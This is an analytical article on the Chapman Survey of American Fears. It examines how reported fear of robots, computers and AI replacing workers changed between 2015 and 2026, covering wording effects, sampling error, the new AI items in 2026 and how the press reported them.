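The 2015 survey item was about robots replacing the workforce. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* (2022) lists the next version as "Computers replacing people in the workforce". *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2024* (Rapoport and Kline, 2024) lists the newest as "Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce", and the 2025 questionnaire uses the same wording. None of the three versions mentions the respondent's own job, so a retired person can report as much fear as someone who is about to be laid off.

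The table compares this fear with the average for cyberterrorism, corporate tracking and government tracking. Because the same people rated all four fears, the gap between the columns is more informative than either column alone.

| Wave | Machine in the item | Fear share | Average of the three other fears | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | robots | 28.9% | 43.6% | 14.7 |
| 2016 | computers | 16.6% | 30.8% | 14.2 |
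| 2017 (weighted) | computers | 28.0% | 40.9% | 12.9 |
| 2018 | computers | 30.7% | 48.3% | 17.6 |
| 2019 | computers | 36.8% | 53.9% | 17.1 |
| 2021 | computers | 27.5% | 47.2% | 19.7 |
| 2022 | computers | 27.6% | 47.4% | 19.8 |
| 2023 | computers | 31.6% | — | — |
| 2024 | AI | 46.8% | 51.7% | 4.9 |
| 2025 | AI | 49.2% | 53.1% | 3.9 |

Until 2022, the share of people who feared that technology would replace workers rose and fell by as much as 20 points, but the gap stayed between 13 and 20 points. In 2024 the gap shrank to 5 points. The entire net rise in fear since 2015 also came after 2022, because slightly fewer people feared computers replacing workers in 2022 than had feared robots replacing them in 2015.

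The fear of robots replacing the workforce ranked 25th of 88 fears in 2015. The fear of computers replacing workers had dropped to 65th of 91 by 2022, and the equivalent fear about AI ranked 24th of 85 in 2024. AI therefore ranked about as high in 2024 as robots had in 2015, although the share of respondents who were afraid was 18 points higher. The comparison is rough because the lists contain different fears, but it suggests that worry about automation did not begin with chatbots.

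### From robots to computers

The item fell 12.3 points between 2015 and 2016, when Chapman replaced "robots" with "computers". The new word may explain the drop, since robots are a staple of science fiction, while most people in 2016 had worked with computers for years without losing their jobs to them.

But fears of cyberterrorism and the two kinds of data tracking, whose questions didn't mention machines, also fell in 2016, by an average of 12.8 points. Whatever lowered the other technology fears that year could have lowered this one too.

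The new word may still have lowered the job item's share by a few points, or it may have had no effect. The job item started from a lower share, so it lost 43% of its starting value, compared with an average of 29% for the other three. If it had shrunk in the same proportion as they did, it would have been at about 20.4% in 2016, nearly 4 points above the actual figure. But the survey can't show whether a general drop in fear takes the same number of points from each item or the same proportion.

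### Six waves with the same word

The share of respondents who feared computers would replace workers then more than doubled, from 16.6% in 2016 to 36.8% in 2019. This 20.2-point rise was nearly as large as the 21.6-point rise between 2022 and 2025. The machine named in the survey question did not change between 2016 and 2019.

The other three technology fears rose by 23 points over the same period. Part of the increase came in 2017, when SSRS replaced GfK and used a different panel. The weighted share for the job item rose by 11.4 points that year (8.7 on Chapman's unweighted list). The rest of the increase came in 2018 and 2019, when fears of all kinds became more common. These figures give no evidence of a growing fear of automation in particular.

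Technology fears fell just as broadly after 2019. By January 2021, the share of respondents who feared that computers would replace workers had dropped 9.3 points, to 27.5%, even though the pandemic had put many people out of work. Over the same 17 months, fear of cyberterrorism fell by 8.2 points, of corporate tracking by 7.5, of technology the respondent doesn't understand by 5.8 and of government tracking by 4.4. The 2021 survey also included an item on losing one's job because of the pandemic, which 26.3% feared, almost as many as feared computers replacing workers.

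Fear of machines replacing workers then barely changed between 2021 and 2022, from 27.5% to 27.6%. This makes 2022 a better starting point for the AI years than 2016, when the figure was unusually low. By 2025, the figure had risen 32.6 points from 2016 and 21.6 points from 2022.

### From computers to AI

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of respondents reporting this fear rose by 19.2 points, from 27.6% to 46.8%. Sampling error cannot account for the rise, since the margin of error for a change between those two waves is less than ±6 points.

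A general rise in fear doesn't explain the job item's rise either. The 2022 and 2024 lists have 84 items in common. Three of them, on unemployment, college debt and housing costs, are not comparable because of how Chapman calculated them. Excluding those three and the job item, the remaining 80 rose by an average of 1.5 points. Fears of air pollution, biological warfare and the illness of loved ones each changed by less than 2 points. The largest rises after the job item's were for illegal immigration (10.3 points) and cyberterrorism (9 points).

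Something specific to this item must have happened. The two obvious candidates are OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Chapman's addition of AI to the question in 2024. Nobody could separate their effects with only the 2022 and 2024 waves.

The 2023 survey helps separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the wording change, because it came after ChatGPT's release but still asked about computers. That year, 31.6% of respondents reported the fear. The share had risen 4 points by then, and it rose another 15.2 points when the word changed. This initially suggests that the new word caused most of the increase. The 4-point rise alone is small enough to be chance.

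Other fears complicate the picture, since many of them fell in 2023 and recovered in 2024.

| Item | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (2024: AI) replacing people in the workforce | 27.6% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 60.2% | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Biological warfare | 51.5% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| Cyberterrorism | 49.3% | 49.3% | 58.3% |
| Air pollution | 47.3% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
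| Break-ins | 35.9% | 30.4% | 36.4% |
| Average of the five other fears | 48.8% | 44.1% | 50.5% |

In 2023, before Chapman changed the item's wording, fear of computers replacing workers rose by 4 points while the five other fears fell by an average of 4.7, a relative rise of 8.7 points. In 2024, the job item rose by 15.2 points and the other five by an average of 6.4, a relative rise of 8.8 points.

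On this reading, about half of the increase came before the question included the word "AI". Adding the word can account for at most the other half, and possibly less, because people also had another year to hear about AI and use it. This estimate assumes that the job item would otherwise have followed the five other fears down in 2023 and up again in 2024. Without that assumption, the new word could account for anything up to 15.2 points. Five fears are also a small comparison group, and one of them, cyberterrorism, is itself about technology.

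The item's position in the questionnaire is an unlikely cause. The technology block had the same five items in 2023, 2024 and 2025, apart from the change in the machine named in this item, and the order within the block is random.

It may not be possible to divide the rise cleanly between the change in wording and changes in the world. In 2022 "artificial intelligence" would have reminded many people of films, and by 2024 it would have reminded them of a product that writes emails and computer code. The term could therefore have had a larger effect in 2024 than it would have had two years earlier. "Computers" may also have begun to sound dated as a threat to jobs, so keeping the old wording would have missed some of the new worry.

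A direct test would have randomly given half of the 2024 sample the old word and half the new one. The difference between the halves would have measured the wording effect for that year. The survey has split its sample this way for other subjects. In 2025 SSRS assigned respondents to two groups and showed each a different question on political violence, but everyone got the same version of the AI item.

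### No clear change from 2024 to 2025

The next wave had the same wording, and the fear share rose from 46.8% to 49.2%. The margins of error were ±4.0 points in 2024 and ±3.6 in 2025, which makes the margin for the difference

√(4.0² + 3.6²) = √28.96 ≈ 5.4 points.

The rise of 2.4 points is less than half of that, so it could easily be due to chance. The answers also shifted towards the milder of the two levels that count as fear.

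| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very afraid | 24.8% | 23.9% |
| Afraid | 21.9% | 25.2% |
| Slightly afraid | 30.7% | 29.6% |
| Not afraid | 22.5% | 21.2% |

The share of respondents who were very afraid fell by about one percentage point. The average on the 1-to-4 scale rose only from 2.49 to 2.52. About three-quarters of respondents in both years reported at least slight fear.

Even so, the item climbed from 24th to 17th place. The shorter list explains very little of the climb, because only one of the fears above the item in 2024, the outcome of the presidential election, had left the list by 2025. Fears in the middle of the ranking are close together, with seven no more than 2 points above the AI item in 2024, so a small rise was enough to overtake several.

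Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) lists 49.2% for the AI item in 2025 but leaves the 2024 figure blank and marks the difference "N/A". A 2024 figure exists, and the wording was identical in both years. The table also omits the 2024 figure for collapse of the electrical grid, although Chapman University's 2024 list gives a fear share of 48.8%. The gaps are therefore more likely to be an oversight than a decision that the AI figures were not comparable. Anyone who relies on the table would still wrongly conclude that the AI question began in 2025.

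### Fear of being unemployed

If Americans had become more afraid for their own jobs, the share who fear being unemployed should have risen too. The published figures for that fear are hard to believe at first, falling from 43.9% in 2022 to 24.9% in 2023, then rising to 30.1% in 2024 and 44.6% in 2025.

The questionnaire explains the last jump. Respondents can answer "doesn't apply to me" for unemployment, and in 2025 27.7% did so, many of them presumably retired. Rapoport, Kline and Enterline (2025), in *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025*, report that 32.3% of all respondents were afraid or very afraid of being unemployed. Leaving out those who chose "doesn't apply" gives

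32.3 / (100 − 27.7) ≈ 44.7%,

a tenth of a point from the figure Chapman published. For 2024, however, Chapman published the share of all respondents. Its comparison of the two waves sets one kind of percentage against the other and shows a rise of 14.5 points.

Two other items offered the same answer in both years, and they show the same problem.

| Item | Published change, 2024 to 2025 | All respondents, 2024 and 2025 | Without "doesn't apply", 2024 and 2025 |
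|---|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | +14.5 | 30.1% and 32.3% | 42.6% and 44.7% |
| Not being able to pay off college debt | +20.9 | 22.2% and 19.4% | 47.1% and 43.2% |
| Not having enough money for rent or mortgage | +7.1 | 37.8% and 37.9% | 44.6% and 44.9% |

When both years are calculated the same way, fear of unemployment rose by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Fear of college debt fell under the same calculation, although its published increase is the largest of any item.

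The sharp fall between 2022 and 2023 probably has the same cause in reverse. The 2022 questionnaire would show whether this is right, but that year's college debt figures are strong evidence. Chapman reported that 43.0% were afraid of college debt in 2022. In 2024, more than half of respondents said that the item did not apply to them, so at most 46.9% of the whole sample could have been afraid. If the proportion was similar in 2022, 43.0% of all respondents would be more than nine in ten of those with such debts in the family. Chapman far more likely calculated the percentage without the people who chose "doesn't apply".

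On that assumption, fear of unemployment among the people it applied to hardly changed, going from 43.9% in 2022 to 42.6% in 2024. The job-replacement item rose by 19.2 points over the same period, so fear of AI replacing workers grew without a matching rise in people's fear of losing their own income.

The unemployment item is about the respondent, while the AI item is about people in the workforce, which could mean colleagues, children or the country as a whole. In 2025, 49.2% of all respondents feared AI replacing workers and 32.3% feared being unemployed, so at least about 17% feared AI replacing workers but not becoming unemployed themselves.

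This also affects comparisons within the 2025 list. The published 44.6% for unemployment is only slightly below the 49.2% for AI, but the unemployment figure leaves out more than a quarter of the sample, while the AI figure includes everyone. The difference is 4.6 points as published and 16.9 points when both percentages include all respondents.

In both 2024 and 2025, the block with the unemployment item came directly before the technology block. Respondents had just been asked about rent, debts and losing work when they reached the item on AI, which could have made them more likely to say they were afraid. The order cannot explain the change between 2024 and 2025 because it was the same in both years.

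### Below the top ten in 2026

The item's exact share and wording in 2026 are not on record. It was not among the ten most common fears, so if Chapman asked it again, its share was at most 47.3%, the share of the tenth most common fear, and at least 1.9 points lower than in 2025.

A fall of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. Given the likely margins of error in the two waves, the drop would have to be about 5 points, to roughly 44%, before sampling error became a poor explanation. Fears in general were also lower in 2026. The percentage needed to reach the top ten fell by 5.4 points, so the AI item could have fallen by that much and still kept pace with the fears ranked near it.

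If a smaller share of Americans reported this fear, that would not mean they had become more relaxed about AI and jobs. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). People can expect job losses without fearing them, especially if they think the losses will happen to others.

The item missed the top ten by 5.7 points in 2024 and by 3.5 in 2025. In 2026 the cutoff was low enough that the item's 2025 share of 49.2% would have ranked eighth, just behind AI hurting the economy and ahead of government tracking. That would have given AI a third place in the top ten, from a question unchanged since 2024. The two AI items that did make the top ten were ones Chapman had not asked about before.

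## The 2026 results and the new AI questions

Chapman published the 2026 results on 20 October. Two of the new AI items ranked third and seventh, while most of the older fears ranked near them were less common than a year before. The table compares the 2026 figures from カラパイア with those in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) and *Wave 10* (2024).

| Rank in 2026 | Fear | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change from 2025 |
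|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 65.2% | 69.1% | 61.1% | −8.0 |
| 2 | US involvement in another world war | 55.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% | +2.7 |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | not asked | not asked | 51.9% | — |
| 4 | Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.4% | 58.9% | 51.8% | −7.1 |
| 5 (tied) | Loved ones dying | 57.8% | 55.3% | 50.6% | −4.7 |
| 5 (tied) | Economic or financial collapse | at most 52.5% | 58.2% | 50.6% | −7.6 |
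| 7 | AI hurting the economy | not asked | not asked | 49.7% | — |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 47.9% | 52.7% | 48.9% | −3.8 |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 52.5% | 52.3% | 48.2% | −4.1 |
| 10 | Terrorist attack | 52.7% | at most 52.7% | 47.3% | lower |

In 2024, Bader pointed out that more than half of respondents reported each of the top ten fears. He concluded that Americans were "becoming more afraid in general, about everything", according to Popular Science. By that measure, Americans had become less afraid by 2026. All of the top ten fears were above half again in 2025, but only six were in 2026, including one new AI item.

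### Fears that fell and fears that rose

World war is the only fear in the table whose share rose. Bader connects the rise with the recent conflict with Iran. World war also moved from sixth place to second, but its 2025 share of 55.3% would have been enough for second place in 2026, because every other fear except corruption had dropped below 52%.

Biological warfare and terrorist attacks entered the top ten in 2026 because other fears fell further. The share who feared biological warfare fell by 4.1 points, and Kranjac lists terrorist attacks and air pollution among the fears that fewer Americans reported, as Tangermann notes. In remarks that Ayhan translates, Bader instead describes an increase in fear of biological warfare and terrorist attacks, and suggests that it reflects a general sense of uncertainty.

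Four fears dropped out of the top ten: cyberterrorism, pollution of drinking water, Russia using nuclear weapons, and pollution of oceans, rivers and lakes. Their 2025 shares ranged from 53.5% to 55.9%, so each must have lost at least 6.2 points, unless Chapman stopped asking about it. Chapman did still ask about cyberterrorism. A reader's comment under the カラパイア article puts it 14th with 45.7%, which would be a fall of 10.2 points, but the comment gives no source.

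In 2025, between 52.3% and 52.7% of respondents feared not having enough money for the future, and this fear ranked just outside the top ten. Marketplace reports that it ranked below both leading AI fears in 2026, so the share fell by at least 5 percentage points.

The size of the average fall from 2025 to 2026 depends on which fears are included. The seven fears in the 2026 top ten that have exact figures for both years fell by an average of 4.7 points. The fears in the 2025 top ten fell by an average of at least 5.7 points, assuming that Chapman asked about all of them again. The second figure probably overstates the overall fall, because a fear that ranks high in one year often does so partly by chance and tends to drop back in the next. Choosing fears from the 2026 list creates the opposite bias.

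These are all common fears, and less common ones may have changed differently. Kranjac's full remark is that "a lot of fears went up this year" while many others were lower. Of the fears that went up, the press reports name only world war.

Part of the fall looks like a return from an unusually high 2025. Fear of corrupt officials rose from 65.2% in 2024 to 69.1% in 2025, then fell to 61.1% in 2026, close to its 2022 level of 62.1%. Fear of economic collapse also peaked in 2025.

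This doesn't explain the fears about family. The share of respondents who feared a loved one becoming seriously ill was about the same in 2024 and 2025, then fell by 7.1 points in 2026. It is hard to see what news would have made people less afraid of a relative's illness. The figure also dropped by almost 10 points in 2023 and largely recovered a year later. Swings of this size in such a personal fear suggest that the sample, the weighting or the questionnaire differs between waves. A sample of less fearful people, for example, would lower the figures for most fears at once.

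The margin of error for a change between the two waves is about ±5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the falls of 7 to 8 points. The falls in fear of a loved one's death, biological warfare and government tracking are each small enough to be due to chance.

### One share, several ranks

The share needed to reach the top ten fell from 52.7% in 2025 to 47.3% in 2026, so the same share can rank very differently from wave to wave. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026, at 51.9%. That share would have ranked second in 2015. In 2022 it would have ranked tenth, just ahead of biological warfare, based on Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022). In 2025 it would have ranked 13th at best.

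By contrast, the job-replacement item's 2025 share of 49.2% would have ranked eighth in 2026, at least five places higher than an AI fear shared by 51.9% of people in 2025.

### From one AI item to five

Chapman University (2025) listed AI technology among the subjects of its 2025 survey, but only the job-replacement item mentioned AI. The 2026 survey had at least five AI items, and Marketplace reported that all five ranked in the top 25.

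| AI item in 2026 | Rank | Fear share | Asked before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming the political process | 3 | 51.9% | no |
| Hurting the economy | 7 | 49.7% | no |
| Hurting the environment | about 19 | at most 47.3% | no |
| Replacing people at work | about 20 to 25 | at most 47.3% | yes |
| Harming personal relationships | about 20 to 25 | at most 47.3% | no |

The labels come from press reports, and the full wording may differ. Chapman's survey page still carries the 2025 questionnaire. If Chapman added the new items to the technology block, which is shown in random order, some respondents rated four other AI harms before rating the one about jobs. That could have changed their answers on jobs, so even the jobs item, which Chapman had asked before, may not be fully comparable with 2025.

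The items on the four other harms were new in 2026, although the 2015 survey had included two general items on AI.

The question about AI in politics was new in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its 51.9%. That share could follow a steep rise, a fall or years at the same level. If Chapman had asked the question in 2025 and the share had then dropped 5 points, roughly the average for the other common fears, it would have stood at about 57% in 2025 and ranked fourth. AI would have entered the top ten a year earlier, and the 2026 headlines might have been about Americans becoming less afraid of it.

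The job-replacement item is the only one of the five with a figure for 2025, and its share fell by at least 1.9 points. If the reader's figure for cyberterrorism is right, the drop was at least 3.5 points, because the job item ranked below cyberterrorism. A drop of either size could be due to chance. The job item also fell in rank, from 17th to between 20th and 25th, partly because new AI items ranked above it. Without them, it would have ranked between 17th and 22nd.

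If the 2026 survey had asked only the 2025 questions, fear of AI would have appeared unchanged or slightly lower, and well outside the top ten fears.

### From jobs to politics and the economy

Bader interprets the results to mean that Americans are concerned "not just about what AI might mean for their jobs" but also about its effect on the political system and the economy. The ranking supports this for 2026. The share of respondents who feared AI would harm politics was at least 4.6 percentage points higher than the share who feared it would replace jobs. The share who feared it would harm the economy was at least 2.4 points higher, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

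The results can't show that concern has spread from jobs to these other subjects. Americans may already have worried about AI in politics in 2024 or 2025, when the survey gave them no way to report it. The economy item also overlaps with the jobs item, since someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment could reasonably report that fear under both.

The new items are also difficult to interpret because each combines AI with a subject that people may already fear, so they may measure a mixture of fear of AI and older fears about politics and the economy. The most common fear of all concerns politics, and the political item is the highest of the AI items. Fear of AI harming the economy, at 49.7%, is within a point of fear of economic collapse, at 50.6%. Someone who fears economic collapse has reason to fear anything that could hurt the economy, whether or not it involves AI.

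The overall percentages can't separate the two. Chapman releases its full data sets over time through the Association of Religion Data Archives, an online collection of survey data. With the 2026 data, researchers could check whether those who fear AI hurting the economy are mostly the same people who fear economic collapse. A better test would ask half of the sample about a different cause, such as social media harming the political process, and compare the shares who are afraid.

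The items can also reasonably be taken at face value. AI can affect politics in specific ways, and カラパイア mentions realistic fake images and the spread of inaccurate information. The job-replacement item could not have recorded worries about these. On this view, the 2025 survey undercounted fear of AI, and the new items corrected that.

### AI against a loved one's illness

Tangermann's headline that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer is based on a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the share who fear AI harming the political process and the share who fear a loved one becoming seriously ill. Both shares are rounded, so the actual difference in the sample could be anything from almost zero to 0.2 points.

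Because the same people rated both items, the margin of error for the difference depends on how many feared one of them but not the other. If *d* is the proportion who did, and *n* is the number of respondents, the margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*d* / *n*).

Chapman has not published *d*, the share of respondents who fear exactly one of the two items. If the two fears were unrelated, *d* would be about 50% and the margin of error would be ±4.0 points. If *d* were 30%, the margin would be ±3.1 points. Even if *d* were only 1%, the margin would be ±0.6 points, six times the reported difference. Weighting widens all of these margins. If Chapman surveyed a different group of people, illness would therefore be almost as likely to rank above AI as below it.

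AI harming the political process is clearly among the common fears of 2026. It ranked third, but only 2.2 points separate third place from seventh, so the order of those five fears is also uncertain.

The headline also depended on the fall in fear of illness. If that fear had stayed at its 2025 level of 58.9%, it would have been 7 points ahead of the AI item.

### Other press headlines

Fear fell slightly on the survey's only AI item with a figure for both years, but several outlets reported that fear of AI was growing. The headline at pressetext was *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* ("more and more Americans fear AI"), and the title of Marketplace's web page used the phrase "increasingly fear AI".

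pressetext also writes that more than half of respondents consider AI harmful to the political process. The survey asks how afraid people are of such harm, which is a different question. Some people may fear a harm that they consider unlikely, and others may be sure that AI damages politics without feeling afraid.

Other reports treat AI as one fear. Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), a Greek news report, says that 51.9% of respondents worry about the effects of AI, without limiting this to politics. That figure is probably too low for AI in general, because it leaves out people who fear AI hurting the economy but not politics. The share who fear at least one of the harms is at least 51.9%, and could be much higher if the groups overlap little.

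Marketplace's subheading that Americans are more afraid of AI than of climate change is true of the survey's AI items on politics and the economy, but the article itself ranks fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships just below climate change.

The list shows how many people are afraid of each thing, which is weak evidence of how likely or serious the harm is, or whether anyone can prevent it. That makes the list a poor set of priorities for people who want to improve the world, although David Brancaccio, the Marketplace correspondent who presented the results, suggests using it that way.

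### Hopes and fears about particular technologies

The main fear question has no response option for hope, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to damage elections can report only the second expectation. The 2026 survey included other questions that compared hope and fear about particular technologies.

| More hope than fear | More fear than hope |
|---|---|
| New ways to produce clean energy | Companies using technology to monitor employees |
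| Medical advances that help people live longer | Genetically engineering babies |
| | People forming romantic relationships with AI |

The table follows Marketplace's account, which gives no percentages, so it is unclear how large the majorities were or how many people felt both hope and fear. Ayhan's article likewise mentions hope about clean energy and life-extending medicine, and concern about constant monitoring of employees.

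These answers don't suggest that Americans oppose new technology in general. The two hopeful examples offer benefits that most people want. The other three give employers more power over staff, or bring technology into reproduction and romantic love. Concern about monitoring at work also fits the survey's long record of fear about data tracking, which was common years before AI chatbots.

Only one of the five examples names AI, and it describes an unusual use. It resembles the new item on AI harming personal relationships, and both drew considerable unease. Neither measures how people feel about AI in medicine or energy research, where it might help bring about the advances that respondents were hopeful about. People could welcome a new drug without knowing that AI helped design it.

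## Which Americans fear AI, and why

The most detailed evidence on who fears AI comes from the 2015 wave. Two studies analysed its 1,541 interviews, which GfK conducted more than seven years before the release of ChatGPT. Most respondents had never used a robot or a chatbot, so the studies are a weak guide to who fears AI now.

### Two studies of the 2015 respondents

In *“You’re fired,” says the robot*, McClure (2018), a sociologist at Baylor University, studied what he called "technophobes", people who were afraid or very afraid of at least one of five items in the 2015 survey. Two items were about robots, two were about AI, and one was about technology the respondent doesn't understand, according to *Should We Fear Robots?*, an interview with McClure (Mills, 2017).

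By this definition, 37% of respondents were technophobes, although no more than 28.9% feared any single item. The total is higher because fearing one item was enough to count, so it includes people who were nervous about unfamiliar technology but not about robots or AI.

Two other researchers used a stricter measure in 2017. They left out the item on unfamiliar technology and averaged each person's answers to the other four items on the survey's scale from 1 to 4. They then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, to the 1,489 people who had answered the questions.

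| Group in 2015 | Share of respondents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Not afraid | 44.0% | 1.12 |
| Slightly afraid | 30.0% | 1.98 |
| Afraid | 16.5% | 2.88 |
| Very afraid | 9.5% | 3.85 |

The two most fearful groups make up 26% of the sample, and the researchers suggested a score of 2.5 as the dividing line. A person who was afraid of AI but not at all afraid of the other three things would score only 1.5, but McClure would still have counted that person as a technophobe. The same interviews can therefore produce a headline figure of 26% or 37%, depending on the definition used.

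People who feared one of the four things usually feared the others too. The correlations between the items ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. So in 2015 the job-replacement item measured general unease about robots and AI as well as worry about work. That makes it a better stand-in for fear of AI than its wording suggests, though this may not be true of later versions of the item.

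Chapman asked respondents about robots that make their own decisions, but its published list shortens the item to "robots". The 23.9% fear share therefore applies to those robots, not to robots of every kind.

### Small differences between groups

The 2017 study found that women, people with less education and people with lower incomes were more afraid on average.

| Trait | More fearful group | Less fearful group |
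|---|---|---|
| Sex | women, 1.99 | men, 1.85 |
| Education | high school, 2.06 | bachelor's degree or higher, 1.75 |
| Household income | under $50,000, 2.04 | $50,000 or more, 1.85 |

These gaps are small on a scale from 1 to 4. The largest, for education, is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Sex, age, education, income and employment together accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in scores, so knowing all five would barely have helped predict a respondent's fear of robots and AI.

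McClure also found more fear among women, less educated people, and people who were not white, according to Baylor University's *People afraid of robots much more likely to fear losing their jobs* (2017). Neither study's reported results include political party.

Older people were very slightly more afraid of robots and AI (a correlation with age of 0.05) but much less afraid of becoming unemployed (−0.33), so worry about their own jobs is unlikely to explain why they feared the technology. People without a job were also not clearly more afraid of robots and AI than people with one.

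### Anxiety, unemployment and cause

McClure's technophobes were about three times as likely as other respondents to fear unemployment and nearly three times as likely to fear not having enough money in the future. They also had 95% higher odds of being unable to stop or control worrying and 76% higher odds of feeling that something awful might happen.

The odds of having a problem are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. If 20 in 100 other respondents could not stop worrying, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Odds 95% greater would be about 0.49, which corresponds to 33 in 100 technophobes. Reading "95% greater odds" as "95% more likely", an easy mistake, would give 39 in 100.

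In the abstract, McClure asks whether fears of technology "exacerbate" fears of unemployment and financial insecurity. A cross-sectional survey cannot settle that, because each person answers it only once. Fear of robots may make people worry about their jobs, but people in insecure jobs may also become afraid of robots, and anxious people may report both fears without one causing the other. Part of the link also comes from the definition of a technophobe, since one of its five items is about robots replacing workers.

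McClure said technophobes are "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". In support, Baylor University notes that they feared automation more than romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality. But McClure had selected them for fearing technology, so they would be expected to fear automation more than other things even if they were generally fearful. A better test would compare technophobes with everyone else on fears unrelated to technology.

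In the 2017 study, fear of robots and AI had a correlation of 0.25 with fear of loneliness, 0.23 with fear of unemployment and 0.36 with fear of drones. The researchers suggest that lonely people may see robots as a threat to human company. A simpler explanation is that some people report more fear of everything, though that alone probably doesn't explain why the correlation with fear of drones was higher.

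### AI users and non-users in 2026

By 2026 many respondents had used AI themselves. Madata.GR reports that 46% of those who used it at least once a week feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. The figure for frequent users was still only 1.3 points below the share of all respondents who held the tenth most common fear.

The press reports don't give the number of people in each group. If each group had 400 people and the survey weights varied as much as in 2025, the margin of error for the gap would be about ±8 points. A 9-point gap would then probably be real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

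The two figures also fit awkwardly with the overall fear share of 51.9%. Respondents in neither group presumably used AI less than once a week. If these occasional users were no more afraid than people who never used AI, weekly users made up at most about 41% of respondents, even allowing for rounding. A larger share of weekly users would have brought the overall figure below 51.9%.

Yet *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a report on a national poll by Elon University, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the previous week. Chapman may have counted fewer weekly users because it asked about use differently. Or occasional users may have been more afraid than people who never used AI. In that case, fear would rise with occasional use and fall with frequent use, and it would be wrong to say that the more people use AI, the less they fear it.

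Even a steady decline would have several possible explanations. People may become less afraid as they learn what AI can and can't do, but people who already fear AI, for example because they think it is bad for democracy, may also refuse to use it. カラパイア reports that the researchers do not know whether using AI made people less afraid. Marketplace's David Brancaccio could not tell from the data whether familiarity makes people trust technology or whether "techies" are optimists by nature.

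Age, work and education could affect both AI use and fear of it. Rainie and Anderson found that only 49% of adults who do not work, many of whom are retired, used AI weekly. Education was the strongest group difference in the 2015 data.

Education alone probably could not produce a gap of 9 points, however. Suppose half of weekly users had a degree but only a quarter of people who never used AI did, and that fear was 10 points less common among graduates. Education would then account for a gap of

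(0.50 − 0.25) × 10 = 2.5 points.

Age and income could add to this, but all the group differences in 2015 were small. People's general attitude to technology is a more plausible explanation, because it can directly affect both whether they try AI and how they expect it to turn out.

Chapman could interview the 2026 respondents again a year later, which would help show whether fear fell among those who had started using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has already asked the same people about AI twice, in early 2026 and that summer. It kept 93% of its respondents and divided them into non-users, light users and heavy users. People who choose to start using AI may still differ from those who don't. An experiment that gave some people access at random would avoid this problem.

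### Will fear fall as more people use AI?

Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman, has suggested that fear of AI may decline because the number of users is growing quickly. This depends on the first explanation, that using AI makes people less afraid. It also assumes that nothing else makes them more afraid in the meantime.

Based on the 2026 figures, even if using AI caused the whole gap in fear between weekly users and other Americans, and every American became a weekly user, the share who fear harm to politics would fall only from 51.9% to 46%.

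A more realistic increase in use would have a much smaller effect. Chatbot users grew from 33% to 49% of US adults in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), which cites the Pew Research Center. If fear became 9 points less common among the new users, the national share would fall by

0.16 × 9 ≈ 1.4 points.

Chapman's survey is too small to detect a change of that size. One bad month of news about AI could easily cancel it out.

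Americans' use of AI and their concern about it have both grown since 2022. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% in 2026, so most of the growth in concern came in a single year. Fear on Chapman's job-replacement item also rose between 2022 and 2025, perhaps partly because of its new wording. These trends don't rule out that using AI lowers concern by 1 or 2 points, but any such effect has been too weak to bring overall concern down.

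*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so this does not mean that AI use causes fear, but it makes it harder to assume that a country will become less fearful once most of its people use AI.

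Using AI might ease people's vague fears of it, but it can also give them new, more specific ones. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of people who used language models said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

### Party, age, sex and education since 2024

Chapman University collects background data "allowing for examinations of how fears vary by different groups" (*Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024*, 2024). But the supporting documents on its 2025 survey page are lists of fears, a methods report and a comparison of waves, with no table breaking down answers to the AI question by party, age, sex or education. Press reports on the 2026 results break down the AI answers only by how often people use AI.

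Using the 2015 results to fill the gap would be risky. Fear of AI harming the political process may depend on party far more than fear of robots did, and people who had used AI at work by 2026 may have viewed it differently from people who had only seen it in films.

A breakdown of the 2026 data would also miss small differences between groups. With about 610 men and 610 women, and weights like those of 2025, the margin of error for the gap between men and women would be about ±6.5 points. Smaller groups, such as adults under 30, would have wider margins. Chapman used the same wording to ask about AI replacing workers in 2024 and 2025, so it could combine those answers to get a sample of about 2,000.

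### Dependence without control

Bader, one of the survey's researchers, argued that people are most afraid of things they depend on but cannot control, which he called "almost a perfect definition of technology" (Nextgov, *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death*, 2015). He said people need technology to shop, talk to others and do business, but have no idea how it works.

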